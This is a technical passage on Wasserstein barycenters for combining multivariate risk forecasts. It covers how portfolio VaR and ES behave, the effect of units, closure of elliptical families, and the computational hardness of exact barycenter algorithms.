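The rule that the barycenter's VaR and ES are the averages of the candidates' values doesn't carry over to portfolios under a joint barycenter. A fixed portfolio's ES under the joint barycenter is at most the weighted average of the candidates' ES, because the portfolio's loss there is the weighted average of its losses under the coupled draws, and averaging losses can't raise ES above the average of their ES. The linear pool's ES is at least that weighted average.

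Anyone who needs only the risk of one portfolio can avoid computing a multivariate barycenter by turning each joint forecast into a distribution of that portfolio's loss and averaging the quantiles of those distributions. The result is a one-variable barycenter, so its VaR and ES are exactly the averages of the individual forecasts' VaRs and ESs.

### The effect of units

Units don't matter with one variable, but with several, changing the units of only one can change the combined forecast. Suppose the second loss in the last example is recorded in units a tenth of the size, making its numbers ten times larger. Converted back to the original units, the barycenter gives the first loss a variance of 0.36 and the second a variance of 1.00, instead of 0.80 for each. The first loss's 99 percent VaR drops from 2.08 to 1.40, a level that loss would exceed 8 percent of the time if the forecasters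 are right about it.

This happens because the squared distance adds up the squared gaps in both variables, so the second loss, which has larger values, almost entirely determines how the coupling matches draws. One forecaster expects the first loss to be high when the second is high, and the other expects it to be low, so averaging the matched draws cancels most of the variation in the first loss.

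The barycenter of several variables can change with the units they are measured in, while the linear pool gives the same answer in any units. A common remedy is to divide each variable by its typical size, such as its past standard deviation. Another is to scale the variables by how much their errors matter. Either way, someone has to decide what gap in one variable is equivalent to a given gap in another. Le Coz and colleagues didn't face this problem, because each of their joint distributions covered a single weather variable at different times.

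### Families beyond the normal

The normal formula extends to other location-scatter families. Such a family starts from one standard distribution with zero means, unit variances and no correlation. Its other members come from stretching that distribution with a symmetric positive definite matrix and then shifting it.

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues stated that the barycenter stays in the family whenever the standard distribution has a density, and several later papers repeated the claim. Aldrigo (2026), in *On the closure under barycenters of location-scatter families with a normalized generator*, shows that it is false. The counterexample starts with three points with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Stretching them in two different ways gives two forecasts with three possible outcomes each, but their barycenter has four, so it can't be a stretched and shifted version of the original three.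 Replacing each point with a tiny disc gives a distribution with a density, and the claim still fails.

Aldrigo also proves that the claim is true if the standard distribution is unchanged by any rotation. Such distributions produce the elliptical families, which include the normal distributions and the multivariate Student t distributions with the same degrees of freedom. The original argument matched only covariances, and its maps can rotate the standard distribution before stretching it. The argument therefore works only if that rotation leaves the distribution unchanged.

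Arias-Serna and colleagues built their model of multivariate VaR on barycenters of location-scatter families. They compared it with simple and advanced models based on copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one, and applied it to US market indices during the COVID-19 crisis. They report that it performed satisfactorily in both ordinary and volatile periods. By Aldrigo's result, such a model is safest with elliptical distributions. Under these, joint crashes and joint booms are equally likely, which may describe stock markets poorly.

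VaR also needs a new definition when the loss has several components. *Monge-Kantorovich superquantiles and expected shortfalls with applications to multivariate risk measurements* (Bercu, Bigot and Thurin, 2024) uses optimal transport to extend VaR and ES to this case, working outwards from the centre of the distribution.

### General distributions and the limits of computation

For forecasts given as draws, an exact method considers every way of choosing one draw from each candidate. The weighted average of the chosen draws is a possible outcome of the barycenter, and a linear program finds the probability of each outcome. With 10 candidates and 100 draws each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Some barycenter uses at most 991 of them, but finding which ones is difficult.

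Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2020), in *Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension*, give an exact algorithm that avoids listing all the choices. Its running time grows roughly as the total number of draws raised to the power of the number of variables. For 1,000 draws in total, that factor is a million with two variables and 10³⁰ with ten.

A much better algorithm for many variables probably doesn't exist. *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2021) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm's running time can grow only polynomially with the numbers of candidates, draws and variables. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe. Under a similar assumption, even getting arbitrarily close to the smallest weighted sum of squared distances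 is hard. But combining two or three forecasts is manageable, because three lists of 100 draws give only a million choices.

Practical methods therefore give up some accuracy or certainty. One method fixes a grid of possible outcomes and optimizes only their probabilities, but with 100 values per variable, the grid has 10⁴ points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Another version needs less computation because it allows only outcomes that appear in the candidates' own lists. Its weighted sum of squared distances is at most twice the smallest possible. This is a weak guarantee, since the linear pool satisfies it too. For two equally weighted forecasts, one certain of 0 and the other certain of 4, the sum is 8 for the linear pool and 4 for the barycenter.

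The fixed-point method of Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues also works beyond normal distributions. It starts with a guess, finds the plan that moves the guess to each candidate with the least average squared movement, and then sends every point to the weighted average of its destinations. Repeating these steps never increases the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances from the guess to the candidates. One step gives the exact barycenter for one variable, but with several variables the method can stop at the wrong answer. Their paper constructs an example with two different stopping points. Trying several starting guesses reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

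Entropy regularization, which can widen a forecast, also speeds up the computation. The algorithm repeatedly rescales a spread-out transport plan until its row and column totals match the two distributions it connects. For two multivariate normal forecasts, Cumings-Menon and Shin give a recursion guaranteed to find the regularized covariance matrix.

Even an exact algorithm can give a poor forecast if there are few draws and many variables. In very high dimensions, independent draws are all about equally far apart, so the best matching is hardly better than a random one. Averaging two randomly matched draws halves the variance, so the barycenter of two samples from the same distribution can have only about half the variance of that distribution.

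Le Coz and colleagues found this shrinkage in their weather forecasts and avoided it with a normal approximation. They estimated each model's means and covariance matrix and computed the barycenter of the corresponding normal distributions. They then shifted and stretched each model's runs to match the barycenter's means and covariances, and pooled the adjusted runs. The pooled forecast keeps some of the shape of the original forecasts, because only the adjustment relies on the normal assumption.
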